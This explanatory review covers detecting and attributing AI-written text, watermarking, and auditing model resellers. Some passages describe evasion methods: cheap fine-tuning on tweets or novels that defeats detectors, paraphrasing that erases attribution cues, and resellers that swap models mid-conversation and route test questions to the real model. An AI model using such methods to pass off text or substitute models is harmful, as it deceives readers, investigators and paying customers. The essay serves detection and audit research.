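A detector that made no errors on 1,000 human passages could still plausibly have a true false-positive rate as high as 0.3%, or 30 false accusations in 10,000 human-written essays. The audit included machine-written passages only from aligned models, so it did not measure how often Pangram misses base-model text.

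In 2026, Anand and colleagues tested detectors on text from eight smaller open models. Pangram, OriginalityAI and GPTZero supplied free credits for the study. Average accuracy in telling aligned text from human text was 98% for Pangram, 91% for GPTZero, 90% for OriginalityAI and 82% for Binoculars. OriginalityAI tended to label human writing as AI. On scientific abstracts, Pangram and GPTZero were each only 60% accurate. That result may rest on few texts, since Pangram's overall average is higher than the unweighted average of its scores for the five domains.

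Averages can also hide errors that fall mainly on particular groups of writers. Hans and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which commercial detectors wrongly flagged 48% to 76% of English-test essays by non-native speakers. In Hans and colleagues' own test on learners' essays, Binoculars classified 99.67% correctly. But its accuracy was 68% when Basani and Chen tested it on a different collection, written by German and Spanish speakers, and all the detectors they tested did worst on beginners' texts. Jabarian and Imas's audit did not include student essays, so its near-zero error rates may not apply to learners of English.

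## Tuning an aligned model again on human writing

Before any further training, aligned models are easy to detect, largely because detectors respond to traces of post-training, as Xu, Zhong and colleagues also found in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026). Training these models again on human writing can remove many of the traces. When researchers trained aligned models on novels or tweets, commercial detectors mostly failed to recognise the models' text as AI-generated. But the text can still resemble that of the model family it came from, and a detector trained on text from other tuned models can catch most of it.

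### Imitating novelists

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, compared AI models with 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes. The task was to write up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 acclaimed authors, such as Margaret Atwood or Han Kang. The writers received 20 passages by that author, a description of the author's style and an outline of the excerpt's content.

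In one condition, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same prompt as the writers. In the other, the researchers fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each of 30 living authors, using that author's complete works. They split the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe each one, and trained the model to reproduce the passage from its description. They left the passages that the excerpts were meant to emulate out of the training data. GPT-4o was already an aligned model, so this added SFT on human prose to its earlier post-training.

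The 28 writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, without knowing which was which. They chose the excerpt that was better written or, when also shown the author's original passage, the one closer to it in style. The table shows how often they chose the AI excerpt, calculated from the study's odds ratios.

| | Prompted: style | Prompted: quality | Fine-tuned: style | Fine-tuned: quality |
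|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert writers | 29% | 27% | 74% | 58% |
| General readers | 51% | 57% | 80% | 70% |

The odds ratios look more dramatic because they divide the odds of choosing the AI excerpt by the odds of choosing the human one, so a preference of 74% to 26% becomes a ratio of about 8. For the experts' judgements of style, the ratio rose from 0.16 to 8.16. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) gives simpler figures for the same experiment. Experts preferred human writing in 82.7% of comparisons with prompted models and AI writing in 62% of comparisons with fine-tuned ones. These figures probably differ from the table because they count the majority verdict on each pair.

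The experts modestly preferred the quality of the fine-tuned excerpts, with a 95% confidence interval of about 52% to 63%. The researchers used only one excerpt from each tuned model and paired it with three human ones, so all the fine-tuning results come from 30 AI texts.

The researchers also ran the excerpts through two detectors and counted a score of at least 0.9 as a detection. Neither detector flagged any of the 150 human excerpts.

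| | Prompted AI | Fine-tuned AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 97% | 3% |
| GPTZero | 91% | 0% |

Pangram's 3% is one text out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be as high as 17%, which is still far below 97%. The choice of model can't explain the gap either. Pangram missed at most five of the 150 prompted excerpts, so it must have caught at least 45 of the 50 that came from ordinary GPT-4o.

Ordinary GPT-4o also corrected grammar and awkward phrasing in the fine-tuned excerpts. This could have brought back some of the assistant style, but the detectors still missed the texts. Readers therefore judged the combined work of a tuned model and an AI editor.

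Prompting alone is much less effective than fine-tuning at hiding AI text from detectors, even with newer models. Epoch AI, a research group, gave Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro five passages by an author and asked for a new piece in the same style. In June 2026, the detectors Pangram, GPTZero and OriginalityAI missed 10% to 18% of these imitations, compared with at most 1% of texts from a basic prompt. They missed 1% to 5% of the imitations of fiction and 24% to 29% of those of scientific writing.

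### Does detectability explain readers' preferences?

Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that fine-tuning reversed the experts' preferences because it removed stylistic quirks that had made the text detectable. In the prompted condition, the odds that an expert would choose an excerpt for its style fell by a factor of 6.3 as Pangram's score rose from 0 to 1. General readers' choices varied much less with the score. After fine-tuning, the drop among experts largely disappeared.

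This evidence is weaker than it seems because Pangram scored most human excerpts at 0 and most prompted ones at 1, so its score was almost a label for whether a human or a model had written the text. The factor of 6.3 therefore seems to reflect the same preference for human writing as the experts' odds ratio of 0.16, which is equivalent to a factor of 6.25 in favour of the human excerpt. After fine-tuning, nearly all the excerpts scored low, which left little variation for testing whether detectability still mattered.

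A mediation analysis estimated how much of the link between detectability and preference was explained by measurable features of style. Cliché density accounted for 16.4% of the link in the prompted condition and a statistically insignificant 1.3% after fine-tuning. Three features together accounted for 25.4% in the prompted condition, so most of the link remained unexplained. Experts may have disliked other things about the prompted text, or preferred the fine-tuned models' closer imitations.

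General readers tended to prefer the prompted AI excerpts for their quality, even though the detector Pangram flagged nearly all of them as AI-generated.

The experiment covers only the visible style of single texts. Each model supplied one excerpt, so the results can't show whether the tuned models' answers became more varied. The experiment also did not measure calibration.

### Social media posts

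Dawkins, Fraser and Kiritchenko (2025), in *When Detection Fails*, found a similar loss of detectability in tweets. They misleadingly call GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two Llama Instruct models "base" models, although all four had already been through post-training. Their "base" results therefore describe ordinary aligned models before the extra tuning.

The researchers trained these models further on 800 or 2,000 tweets about random topics, which cost at most $26 per model and took at most three hours. The models then wrote tweets on 11 controversial subjects, such as Brexit and abortion, each matching a human tweet in topic and stance. The table shows how accurately people and detectors told GPT-4o's tweets from human ones. The tuned version is the one trained on 2,000 tweets.

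| | Before extra tuning | After extra tuning |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.2% | 53.9% |
| Classifier trained on the same model's tweets | 99.9% | 71.6% |
| GPTZero | 94.5% | 49.4% |
| Binoculars | 56.9% | 49.9% |

The detectors would have scored 50% by guessing. People did not do much better than that even before the extra tuning, so their accuracy had little room to fall.

Some of the original clues to machine authorship were crude. On a scale from −1 to 1, where 0 means no difference from human tweets, ordinary GPT-4o scored 0.92 for emojis and 0.60 for length. The extra tuning reduced these scores to 0.05 and 0.08. It overcorrected for hashtags, moving the score from 0.26 to −0.29, so the tuned model used fewer than people did. The near-perfect detection of ordinary GPT-4o may therefore have depended partly on features that a small set of human examples could change.

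A classifier trained on the tuned model's tweets was right 71.6% of the time, so the tweets still had a fingerprint. That accuracy is too low to judge a single tweet, but it could help to judge an account that posts many. If errors were independent and equally common for human and AI tweets, the majority label across 11 tweets would be right about 94% of the time. Real errors are probably correlated, since one person's writing habits can cause the same error repeatedly.

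Investigators would rarely have labelled text from a private model, however. A classifier trained on tweets from ordinary GPT-4o was only 50.5% accurate on tweets from the tuned version. Training on tweets from the copy tuned on 800 examples raised accuracy to 69.4%, and even tweets from a tuned Llama model raised it to 67.0%. The similarities between the tuned models therefore came mostly from their shared training tweets or the task, not from a shared model family.

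Dawkins and colleagues conclude that access to closely related tuned models is not a viable basis for detection. This is reasonable for single tweets, but the 69.4% result shows that a related model can reveal much of the remaining signal. Tweets are also a hard case because they are short.

### Traces of the model family

Shi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *PhantomHunter*, studied longer texts and found a more persistent signal. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on scientific abstracts, saved checkpoints along the way and tested two detectors on text from each. Both detectors became less accurate as the training data grew, and one, SeqXGPT, had lost 41 percentage points after 11.3 million tokens.

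The researchers then tuned chat versions of Llama 2, Gemma and Mistral on different subjects and compared token probabilities across the resulting models. Models from the same family usually resembled one another. One tuned Llama model, for example, had a similarity of at least 0.92 with the other Llama models and at most 0.90 with any Gemma or Mistral model. One exception was the original Gemma model, which was closer to the Mistral models than to its own tuned versions.

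Their detector, PhantomHunter, uses this resemblance in three steps:

1. It runs a text through the original Llama, Gemma and Mistral models and records the probability that each gives to every token.
2. A neural network uses these probabilities to estimate which family produced the text.
3. Several classifiers, each specialising in one family, judge whether the text is machine-written. The family estimate determines how much weight each judgement gets.

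The researchers trained PhantomHunter on text from the original models and some of their tuned versions, along with human text. They tested it on versions tuned on subjects absent from its training data. Its macro-F1 was between 96 and 97 for both scientific abstracts and answers to questions. When they replaced the token probabilities with features from a general text classifier, the score fell to between 81 and 90.

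PhantomHunter was much worse at identifying the model family, with macro-F1 scores between 61 and 81. It can therefore detect machine text without reliably identifying its source, and family resemblance may not be the main reason it works. SeqXGPT, the detector that had lost 41 points, scored about 93 on abstracts in the main comparison. Training on examples from tuned models may therefore account for much of the recovery, with the family-aware design adding a smaller improvement.

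Shi and colleagues also tested four commercial detectors, not including Pangram or GPTZero. At a false-positive rate of 1%, these caught between 33% and 70% of the machine texts, while PhantomHunter, which had the advantage of training on similar material, caught 99%. The test on abstracts included only 208 human texts, too few to measure a low false-positive rate precisely.

PhantomHunter also needs to run the original models to obtain their token probabilities. That is possible for open models but not for GPT-4o, whose tuned versions imitated novelists and wrote the tweets that were hardest to detect. Shi and colleagues tested PhantomHunter on tuned models from only three families, so its accuracy on other families is unknown.

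*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides separate evidence that tuned models keep traces of their origin. The method relies on a model memorizing recent training examples slightly better than earlier ones. By prompting tuned versions of two open model families, the researchers could usually detect the order of the original model's pretraining data.

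Without access to the tuned model, the test is much harder. One version needed several hundred thousand tokens of text. Another could work with a few hundred tokens, but it required retraining copies of the original model, and in small experiments it failed after enough further tuning. Both versions also require the original training order, which few developers publish.

Further tuning can weaken a model's old fingerprint, but it can also add a new one. In *Every Model Leaves a Trace*, Modarres, Tourajmehr and colleagues (2026) found that stronger tuning on mathematics made a model's text easier to distinguish from that of its starting model. Their classifier had only two candidates to choose between, and identifying the exact model is harder when the candidates are unknown.

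### What a negative result can show

A negative result is good evidence of human authorship only if the detector would probably have caught the kind of AI text in question. Suppose a collection contains 500 human and 500 AI texts, and the detector has Pangram's error rates from the study of novelists. It flags no human texts and misses 3% of texts from ordinary models and 97% from tuned ones.

| AI texts from tuned models | AI texts missed | Share of unflagged texts written by AI |
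|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 3% |
| 100 of 500 | 109 | 18% |
| All 500 | 485 | 49% |

In the last case, a negative result gives the user almost no information, because half the texts were AI-written to begin with. The 97% comes from only 30 short literary excerpts, so these figures are an illustration, not an estimate for essays or news articles.

A detector that fails to flag a tuned model's text may even score it as more human than real human writing. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Tricks Detectors*, trained three models further on books by authors such as Jane Austen and Mark Twain. For one model, Fast-DetectGPT had an AUROC of 0.09, so it usually rated the real author's text as more machine-like than the imitation. Reversing the score would have given an AUROC of 0.91, but a user would have to know to reverse it. A possible reason is that language models have partly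 memorised these classic books and so assign their text high probability. The starting models were base models, so the loss of assistant style can't explain the reversal.

Preference training aimed at detectors can also lower their scores, as work discussed in *Team DArgk at the 2026 ELOQUENT lab* (2026) shows.

Investigators need evidence from outside the text when an organised influence campaign could have tuned its own model. Dawkins and colleagues suggest looking at how often accounts post and whether groups of them act together.

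## Identifying which model wrote a text

Aligned models from different companies often give similar answers to the same question, but a classifier can usually identify which company's model wrote an answer. The answers share ideas but differ in small patterns of wording and layout, which the classifier can combine over a passage. These patterns come partly from pretraining and supervised fine-tuning, and it is unclear how much preference fine-tuning adds. A model can also pick up another model's patterns by training on its outputs or just by continuing its conversation.

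### Similar ideas, different habits

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sampled 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended requests. They used sentence embeddings to measure how similar the answers were in meaning, with 1 as the same. For answers from one model to the same request, the average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, one of the closest pairs, both used the words "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a line of phone cases. Jiang and colleagues leave open whether the cause is pretraining data, alignment or training on other models' outputs.

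Some of this similarity arises because the models are answering the same request. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) reanalysed answers from 43 of the original study's models in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* Answers to the same request that expressed different ideas still had a median similarity of 0.70 to 0.72, so metaphors comparing time to a river and to a thief could easily score 0.7. Some convergence remains after allowing for this. Between 20% and 32% of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8, but the original study's pairs did so two to three times as often. About 90% of the metaphors about time involved a river. Neither study includes human answers for comparison, and people have compared time to a river since antiquity.

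The models' answers also overlap, but they are not interchangeable. Jiang and colleagues found that the 50 most similar answers to each request came from about eight models on average. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated that this number would be about 22 if the answers were thoroughly mixed and 1 if each model's answers were entirely separate.

A classifier can tell which model wrote a text even when the models express the same ideas. Suppose two models always compare time to a river, but where either "but" or "however" would fit, one chooses "however" 55% of the time and the other 45%. A guess based on one such choice is right 55% of the time. With 100 independent choices, a classifier would be right about 84% of the time, and with 400, about 98%. Choices in real text are not independent, but a passage contains many kinds of them.

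For *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (2025), Sun, Yin and colleagues trained a classifier on 10,000 answers from each of five chatbots: GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. It identified the source of new answers with 97.1% accuracy, compared with 20% by guessing. The first token alone gave about 50% accuracy, partly because GPT-4o often began with words such as "Certainly".

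### Naming the lab from a single text

Sun and colleagues' classifier had thousands of examples from each model and chose among only five models. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI*, instead gave a language model one text and asked it to name the developer, family and version of the model that wrote the text. It had no list of candidates, writing samples or web access.

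The texts came from 34 models, released by 11 labs between September 2024 and October 2026. Each model wrote 25 short stories, 25 news articles and 25 opinion pieces from the same set of prompts. Five recent models then tried to name the source of each text. The "big three" in the table are Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Model naming the source | Right lab, big three | Right lab, other eight | Right exact model |
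|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 99.8% | 35.1% | 10.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 97.8% | 19.8% | 5.8% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 97.5% | 12.0% | 7.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 58.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |

The first three models described the styles of the big labs' models in much the same way. They associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés. They also cited punctuation that an editor could easily change, such as the spaces Claude puts around dashes.

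Opus 5.5 recognised 98% of the big three's texts, but this does not show how often it is right when it names one of those labs. Across all 34 models, it named the right lab for only 50% of texts. The reported figures imply that about 62% of the texts came from the other eight labs, and it got four fifths of those wrong. If it attributed all of those misidentified texts to big-three labs, it was right only about 43% of the time when it named one. The true figure depends on which labs it wrongly named, and it would be higher in a collection with fewer texts from smaller labs.

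Exact versions were much harder to identify. Opus 5.5 named the right version for about half of the texts from three models released before mid-2025, but for none from the 24 models released in 2026. Fable 5.2 identified one of 1,792 texts from those newer models. When wrong, both Opus and Fable usually named an older model from the same lab, probably because their training data contained little or nothing about the newest versions. Opus 5.5 recognised the lab behind two models released after it, which suggests that a lab's style carries over between versions.

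A trained classifier doesn't need prior information about a model, but it has trouble distinguishing closely related models. In the study by Modarres and colleagues, a classifier identified the source among eight model families with 81.4% accuracy, compared with 12.5% by guessing. Between two Llama models, its accuracy was only 61% to 72%, compared with 50% by guessing. Models from different Llama generations were often easier to separate than models of different sizes from the same generation.

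### When one lab's model sounds like another's

Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Argon each attributed at least 89% of the texts from two Chinese open-weight models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Zhipu's GLM-5.3, to Claude. They attributed most texts from xAI's Grok 4.7, Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Max and two MiniMax models to GPT. Desai and colleagues link these errors to distillation, the training of one model on another's outputs. Anthropic has accused Moonshot, Zhipu and others of distilling Claude, and Elon Musk testified that xAI "partly" distilled OpenAI's models.

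A simpler explanation for some of the errors is that a model may name a famous lab when it doesn't recognise a style. Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon attributed about 90% of the texts from an earlier model, Kimi K2, to Claude, but cited few of Claude's particular traits in them.

Kimi K3's style seems closer to Claude's than that of earlier Kimi models. Fable 5.2 correctly attributed 93% of texts from Kimi K2.5 and 77% of those from Kimi K2.6 to Moonshot, so it could recognise the lab's earlier style. Models that attributed Kimi K3 texts to Claude cited Claude's dry wit, and some also cited its spaced dashes or its habit of returning to the opening at the end. These explanations may be after-the-fact rationalisations. Desai and colleagues provide stronger evidence in a separate statistical analysis of style, which found the same shift towards Claude even after they removed the dense style that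 many recent models share.

The shift is consistent with distillation but doesn't prove it. Moonshot could have chosen similar preference data, or its pretraining data could have included many web pages written by Claude.

Sun and colleagues tested whether training on another model's outputs passes on that model's fingerprint. When they fine-tuned base versions of Llama and Gemma on the same set of ChatGPT dialogues, a classifier's accuracy in telling the two models apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%. They then trained one copy of the Qwen2.5-7B base model on answers from Llama's instruction-tuned model and another copy on answers from Gemma's. A classifier told the two copies apart with 98.9% accuracy. Both experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, so a model can acquire a fingerprint without preference training.

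*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) likewise reports that fine-tuning a model on GPT-4o's answers can make the two models harder to tell apart. Among the instruction-tuned models it compares, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o were by far the hardest pair to separate. A small classifier was wrong 48.7% of the time, and a much stronger one 30%. Sun and colleagues separated the same pair with 97.2% accuracy, so results from different tests are hard to compare.

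A distilled model can resemble its teacher more than it resembles other models and still have a distinct fingerprint. Modarres and colleagues used a classifier to tell three distilled models from their larger teachers, and it was right 75%, 78% and 99.6% of the time.

### Which cues survive rewriting

Sun and colleagues altered the texts and trained a new classifier on each altered version to find out what their classifiers relied on. The table shows accuracy for four instruction-tuned models (Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral) and for their base versions. Random guessing would give 25%.

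| What the classifier saw | Instruction-tuned | Base |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 96.3% | 87.3% |
| Words in random order | 88.9% | 68.3% |
| Formatting only | 77.7% | 38.5% |
| Paraphrase by another model | 92.2% | 71.7% |
| Chinese translation | 92.7% | 74.0% |
| One-paragraph summary | 57.5% | 44.7% |

A classifier can identify most of the tuned models' texts from different cues on their own, so removing one kind of cue leaves others. Shuffling the words destroys the grammar and the argument but preserves word frequencies. Translation replaces every English word, but the content and its order remain. Sampling settings left a much weaker trace. When the researchers sampled one model's answers by different methods, a classifier could tell any two methods apart with at most 60% accuracy.

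The classifiers that scored high on rewritten text had trained on text that the same model had rewritten in the same way, but an investigator would rarely know how someone had edited a document.

Modarres and colleagues had a model paraphrase each answer in full. They also cut words from its beginning and end and removed formatting, capitals and punctuation. Together, these changes lowered accuracy across the eight families from 81.4% to 55.9%. With only 50 words of the altered text, accuracy was between 22% and 27%.

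Accuracy depended even more on the task. When trained on other collections of prompts, the classifier identified the model behind 95% of arguments and advice and 88% of creative texts, but only 36% of rewritten texts and 39% of summaries that combined several sources. In those last two tasks, the source material determines much of the wording and structure, which leaves fewer choices that could distinguish one model from another. Attribution should therefore be least reliable when a chatbot polishes something a person has already written, which is one of the most common uses of chatbots.

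### Where the differences come from

Base models have fingerprints too, so post-training can't be the only source. Suzuki, Ri and Takase (2025), in *Natural Fingerprints of Large Language Models*, had six public 7-billion-parameter base models continue the openings of web pages. They then trained their own models on a single dataset and varied one setting at a time.

| Models compared | Accuracy | Guessing |
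|---|---|---|
| Six public base models | 85.0% | 16.7% |
| Three sizes, same data | 55.6% | 33.3% |
| Three learning rates, same data and size | 49.4% | 33.3% |
| Three random seeds, same data and size | 46.1% | 33.3% |
| Three weight-decay settings, same data and size | 43.0% | 33.3% |

The random seed determines a model's initial weights and the order in which it sees the training data. Neither is related to style, but changing the seed still measurably changed the models' text, and the order of the data seemed to affect word frequencies more than the initial weights did. The differences were weak, and a classifier trained on a million texts from each model was still wrong more than half the time. Accuracy was much higher for the public models, which suggests that the choice of training data matters more, although those models also differed in other ways.

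Post-training probably makes models easier to tell apart, but the evidence is not conclusive. In Sun and colleagues' study, a classifier identified which model wrote a text with 96.3% accuracy for the tuned models and 87.3% for the base ones. The tuned models answered chat requests while the base models continued web pages, so the prompts could explain some of the gap. When the classifier compared models in pairs, most of the difference came from Llama and Qwen, which it separated with 81.7% accuracy as base models and 97.8% after tuning. It separated every other base pair with at least 95.7% accuracy. Formatting is the clearest signal that tuning adds, because it identified the tuned models fairly well but was little help with the base ones.

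Tuning can change a fingerprint without removing it. In *Your Large Language Models Are Leaving Fingerprints*, McGovern, Stureborg and colleagues (2024) found that models from the same family often used parts of speech at similar rates. Chat models had a different profile from their base models, slightly closer to that of human writing, but their text was easier to detect than the base models' text. The researchers also tried to remove the fingerprints with RLHF, but the results were inconclusive.

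*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) treats the em dash as a mark of post-training because its frequency varies so much between companies. DeepSeek V3 used it about 28 times as often as Claude Opus 4.6, and Llama models did not use it at all. This inference depends on the companies having pretrained their models on similar text, which outsiders can't check. The paper also acknowledges that supervised fine-tuning data and other design choices affect how often a model uses the em dash, so its frequency isn't evidence of preference training in particular.

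A detector trained only to separate human from AI text can also learn differences between model families. In *Seeing in Pangram Space*, Masrour, Thai and Emi (2026) applied a simple classifier to the internal activations of one such detector, Pangram's own, and identified the source among six model families with up to 91% accuracy. The detector doesn't seem to need this information, since an earlier version represented the families less clearly than its predecessor but was better at telling human from AI text.

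### One model, different preferences

The best way to isolate preference fine-tuning would be to train copies of one model on different preference data and see whether a classifier can tell them apart. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) come close in *Open Character Training*. They trained instruction-tuned versions of Llama, Qwen and Gemma to adopt each of 11 personas, such as sarcastic, nonchalant or poetic. For each persona, another model, GLM 4.5 Air, wrote the preferred answers while playing the part, and the ordinary answers of the model being trained were the rejected ones. They trained on these pairs with DPO, then used supervised fine-tuning on text in which the new persona described itself or talked to itself.

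The training changed style more than content. Versions of Llama with different personas all declined to help when asked where to buy steroids. The nonchalant one called steroids "pretty serious stuff", and the poetic one mentioned rivers carving stone.

The researchers also had each model choose between pairs of traits, drawn from a set of about 150, to see which it tended to express. The average correlation between the three models' trait rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after the same persona training. The same training data can therefore give different models a similar character. A single model can also take on different characters depending on its training data.

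This doesn't show that preference data alone creates a fingerprint. The preferred answers all came from GLM 4.5 Air, so the DPO stage was also a form of distillation, and supervised fine-tuning followed it. GLM 4.5 Air also judged which traits the models expressed, and measuring character is different from testing whether a classifier can identify a text's source. A cleaner experiment would train several copies of one SFT checkpoint on different raters' judgements of the same answers. It would also need copies that differed only in their random seed, because the seed alone might make them distinguishable.

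### A fingerprint that follows the conversation

Customers can use attribution to check whether a service runs the model it advertises. Some companies resell access to other companies' models at a discount, and a dishonest one could substitute a cheaper model. Tian (2026), in *Contagious Fingerprints*, studied a reseller that uses the real model for the first four turns of a conversation and a substitute for the rest. The customer's software resends the whole conversation with each request, so later turns cost more. In Tian's eight-turn conversations, switching after the fourth turn saved 52% to 61% of the bill.

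It also made the substitute harder to detect. Tian trained a classifier to recognise several models and set its threshold so that it would wrongly flag about 5% of genuine replies. The table shows how often the classifier flagged models standing in for Claude Sonnet 5.5. The last column is for a classifier also trained on conversations with a switch.

| Substitute | In its own conversation | After the switch | After retraining |
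|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 97% | 72% | 83% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 87% | 54% | 62% |
| MiniMax M3 | 97% | 55% | 55% |

Retraining did not help with MiniMax M3, which was not in the training data, so an auditor would need to know in advance which substitute a reseller might use. The effect also varies with the model being replaced. When DeepSeek replaced GPT-6.1 Sol, detection fell only from 98% to 92%.

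Models that took over a conversation from another model imitated the style of the earlier replies. This added an average of 6.5 to the classifier's log odds that the original model had written the substitute's reply, which multiplies the odds by more than 600. Much of this shift disappeared when another model had paraphrased the earlier replies. When Tian rewrote them in the style of a third model, the substitute's style moved towards that third model's. Verbatim copying can't explain the effect, because only 1.3% of DeepSeek's eight-word sequences came from the earlier conversation. The imitation was still strong six turns after the switch.

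Asking test questions avoids this problem. A model's answers to requests such as "pick a random digit" are distinctive because tuned models strongly favour certain numbers, and these tests caught every substitute, even after a switch. But a long conversation also changed the genuine models' answers. In a new conversation, Gemma chose 3 as its random digit 94% of the time, while in a long one it chose 7 in 77% of cases. An auditor who compared answers from long conversations with those from new ones would have wrongly accused an honest provider serving Sonnet in 28% of cases, and one serving Gemma every time. Resellers can also spot most such questions and send them to the real model. Asking a model its name is no more reliable, since DeepSeek called itself ChatGPT in 64% of new conversations.

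### Comparing replies to the same conversation

Tian's solution is to give the genuine model the same conversation history. The method, called LINEUP, works as follows:

1. The auditor sends the conversation so far to the official model several times and collects its replies.
2. A scoring function rates how much each reply, including the reseller's, resembles the official model's style.
3. The auditor ranks the reseller's reply among the official ones and repeats the process at later turns.

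Suppose the auditor collects four official replies per turn. If the reseller is honest, its reply is just a fifth reply from the same model, so it has a one in five chance of ranking last. The chance that it ranks last on four turns in a row is one in 625. LINEUP also uses less extreme results. It converts each rank into a number *u*, which is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 if the reseller is honest, and computes

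F = −2 Σ ln u

over the audited turns. Low ranks give a large F. For an honest reseller, F follows a known distribution, so the auditor can choose a false-positive rate without any examples of cheating. A poor scoring function will miss more substitutes, but it won't cause more false accusations.

After four audited turns, LINEUP caught 81% of conversations in which another model had replaced the advertised one, and wrongly flagged 5.6% of those with no substitution. The advertised models were Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. The 16 extra requests cost about $0.45 for Sonnet. A variant that compared the replies' embeddings caught every substitute.

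The auditor needs access to the official model and must use the same sampling settings and reasoning effort as the reseller. Otherwise, an honest reseller with a different temperature could fail the test. At a false-positive rate of 5.6%, a single failed conversation is weak grounds for an accusation, so the auditor should test several.

LINEUP works only when the auditor has the conversation, which someone tracing a single document usually doesn't. Desai et al. and Sun et al. tested texts that models wrote in response to a single request. Tian's results suggest that if a person starts a report with Claude and finishes it with DeepSeek, the later pages may still look like Claude's.

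## Watermarks on models with few plausible next words

A watermark steers a model's choice among plausible next tokens. Aligned models tend to have fewer of these, so their text should be harder to mark than text from their base versions. Most of the evidence supports this, but the closest comparisons of base and tuned models involve only supervised fine-tuning, so the separate effect of preference fine-tuning is unknown.

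### The green-list watermark

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, introduced the best-known method. Each time the model writes a token, the software does the following:

1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to seed a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary into a green list, which contains a share γ of the tokens, and a red list, which contains the rest.
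3. The software adds a constant, δ, to the logit of every green token.
4. It applies the softmax and samples a token as usual.

Adding δ to a token's logit multiplies its probability by *e* to the power of δ, before rescaling. If δ is 2, the factor is about 7.4. The split depends on the previous token, so the watermark does not favour the same words everywhere.

Anyone with the key can recreate the lists from the text without running the model. Ordinary text of T tokens should contain about γT green ones. If it actually contains G, the test computes

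z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

which is the number of standard deviations by which the count exceeds its expected value. With a threshold of 4, the false-positive rate is about 3 in 100,000. This calculation assumes that the tokens' colours are independent, but a repeated pair of words gets the same colour every time. Detectors therefore count each pair only once.

A stricter version of the watermark bans red tokens altogether. Sixteen tokens are then enough to reach a z of 4, but the model sometimes can't write "Obama" after "Barack". Adding δ avoids this because a near-certain token keeps most of its probability even when it is red. For the same reason, near-certain tokens add very little to the signal.

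### How much text the test needs

Suppose half the vocabulary is green, each token's colour is independent, δ is 2, and the model always chooses between two equally likely tokens. Both tokens are green a quarter of the time, and both are red another quarter. In the remaining half of cases, the model picks the green token 88% of the time (7.4/8.4). Overall, about 69% of the chosen tokens are green.

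Now suppose one token has a probability of 98%. When that token is red and the other is green, the watermark raises the other token's probability only from 2% to 13%. The overall green share is about 53%, barely above the 50% expected in unmarked text.

| Probabilities of the possible tokens | Effective options | Green share | Tokens for an average z of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four at 25% | 4 | 81% | 42 |
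| 50% and 50% | 2 | 69% | 110 |
| 90% and 10% | 1.38 | 61% | 340 |
| 98% and 2% | 1.10 | 53% | 3,900 |

The required length is inversely proportional to the square of the excess over 50%, so an excess one sixth as large requires about 36 times as much text. Even at the lengths in the table, only about half the texts would pass the test, because z varies around its average.

The provider can compensate with a larger δ. At a δ of 4, the last case would need about 230 tokens instead of 3,900, but the model would then choose the 2% token about 14% of the time. This does a lot of harm if the token is a wrong date, though little if it is a synonym.

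Real text mixes predictable and unpredictable tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measure the available choice with a quantity they call spike entropy:

S = Σ p / (1 + mp)

where m depends on γ and δ. They prove that the expected green share is at least a constant times the average of S over the text. With the settings above, the constant is 0.88 and m is 0.76. The theorem then guarantees at least 64% green tokens when two tokens are equally likely and 51% when one has 98%, slightly below the exact values.

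The watermark was tested on OPT-1.3B, a base model from Meta, which continued news articles for 200 tokens. The texts averaged 159.5 green tokens, for a z-score of about 8.4, and 98.4% of roughly 500 texts passed the threshold of 4. The failures were mostly low-entropy texts, typically passages the model had memorised. All 375 texts with the highest entropy passed. A base model continuing news articles therefore usually has enough plausible next words for the watermark to be detected.

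### Aaronson's scheme and SynthID-Text

The green-list method distorts the model's distribution, since green tokens appear more often than they otherwise would. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist then working at OpenAI, proposed a scheme that avoids this. The secret key and the preceding tokens determine a number u between 0 and 1 for every token in the vocabulary. The software picks the token with the highest value of

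u^(1/p)

where p is the token's probability. Averaged over all possible keys, each token still appears with probability p, so researchers call the scheme distortion-free.

Suppose two tokens have u values of 0.4 and 0.9. If they are equally likely, the formula gives 0.16 and 0.81, so the second token is chosen. If the first has a probability of 98%, the formula gives about 0.39 and 0.005, so the first is chosen despite its lower u.

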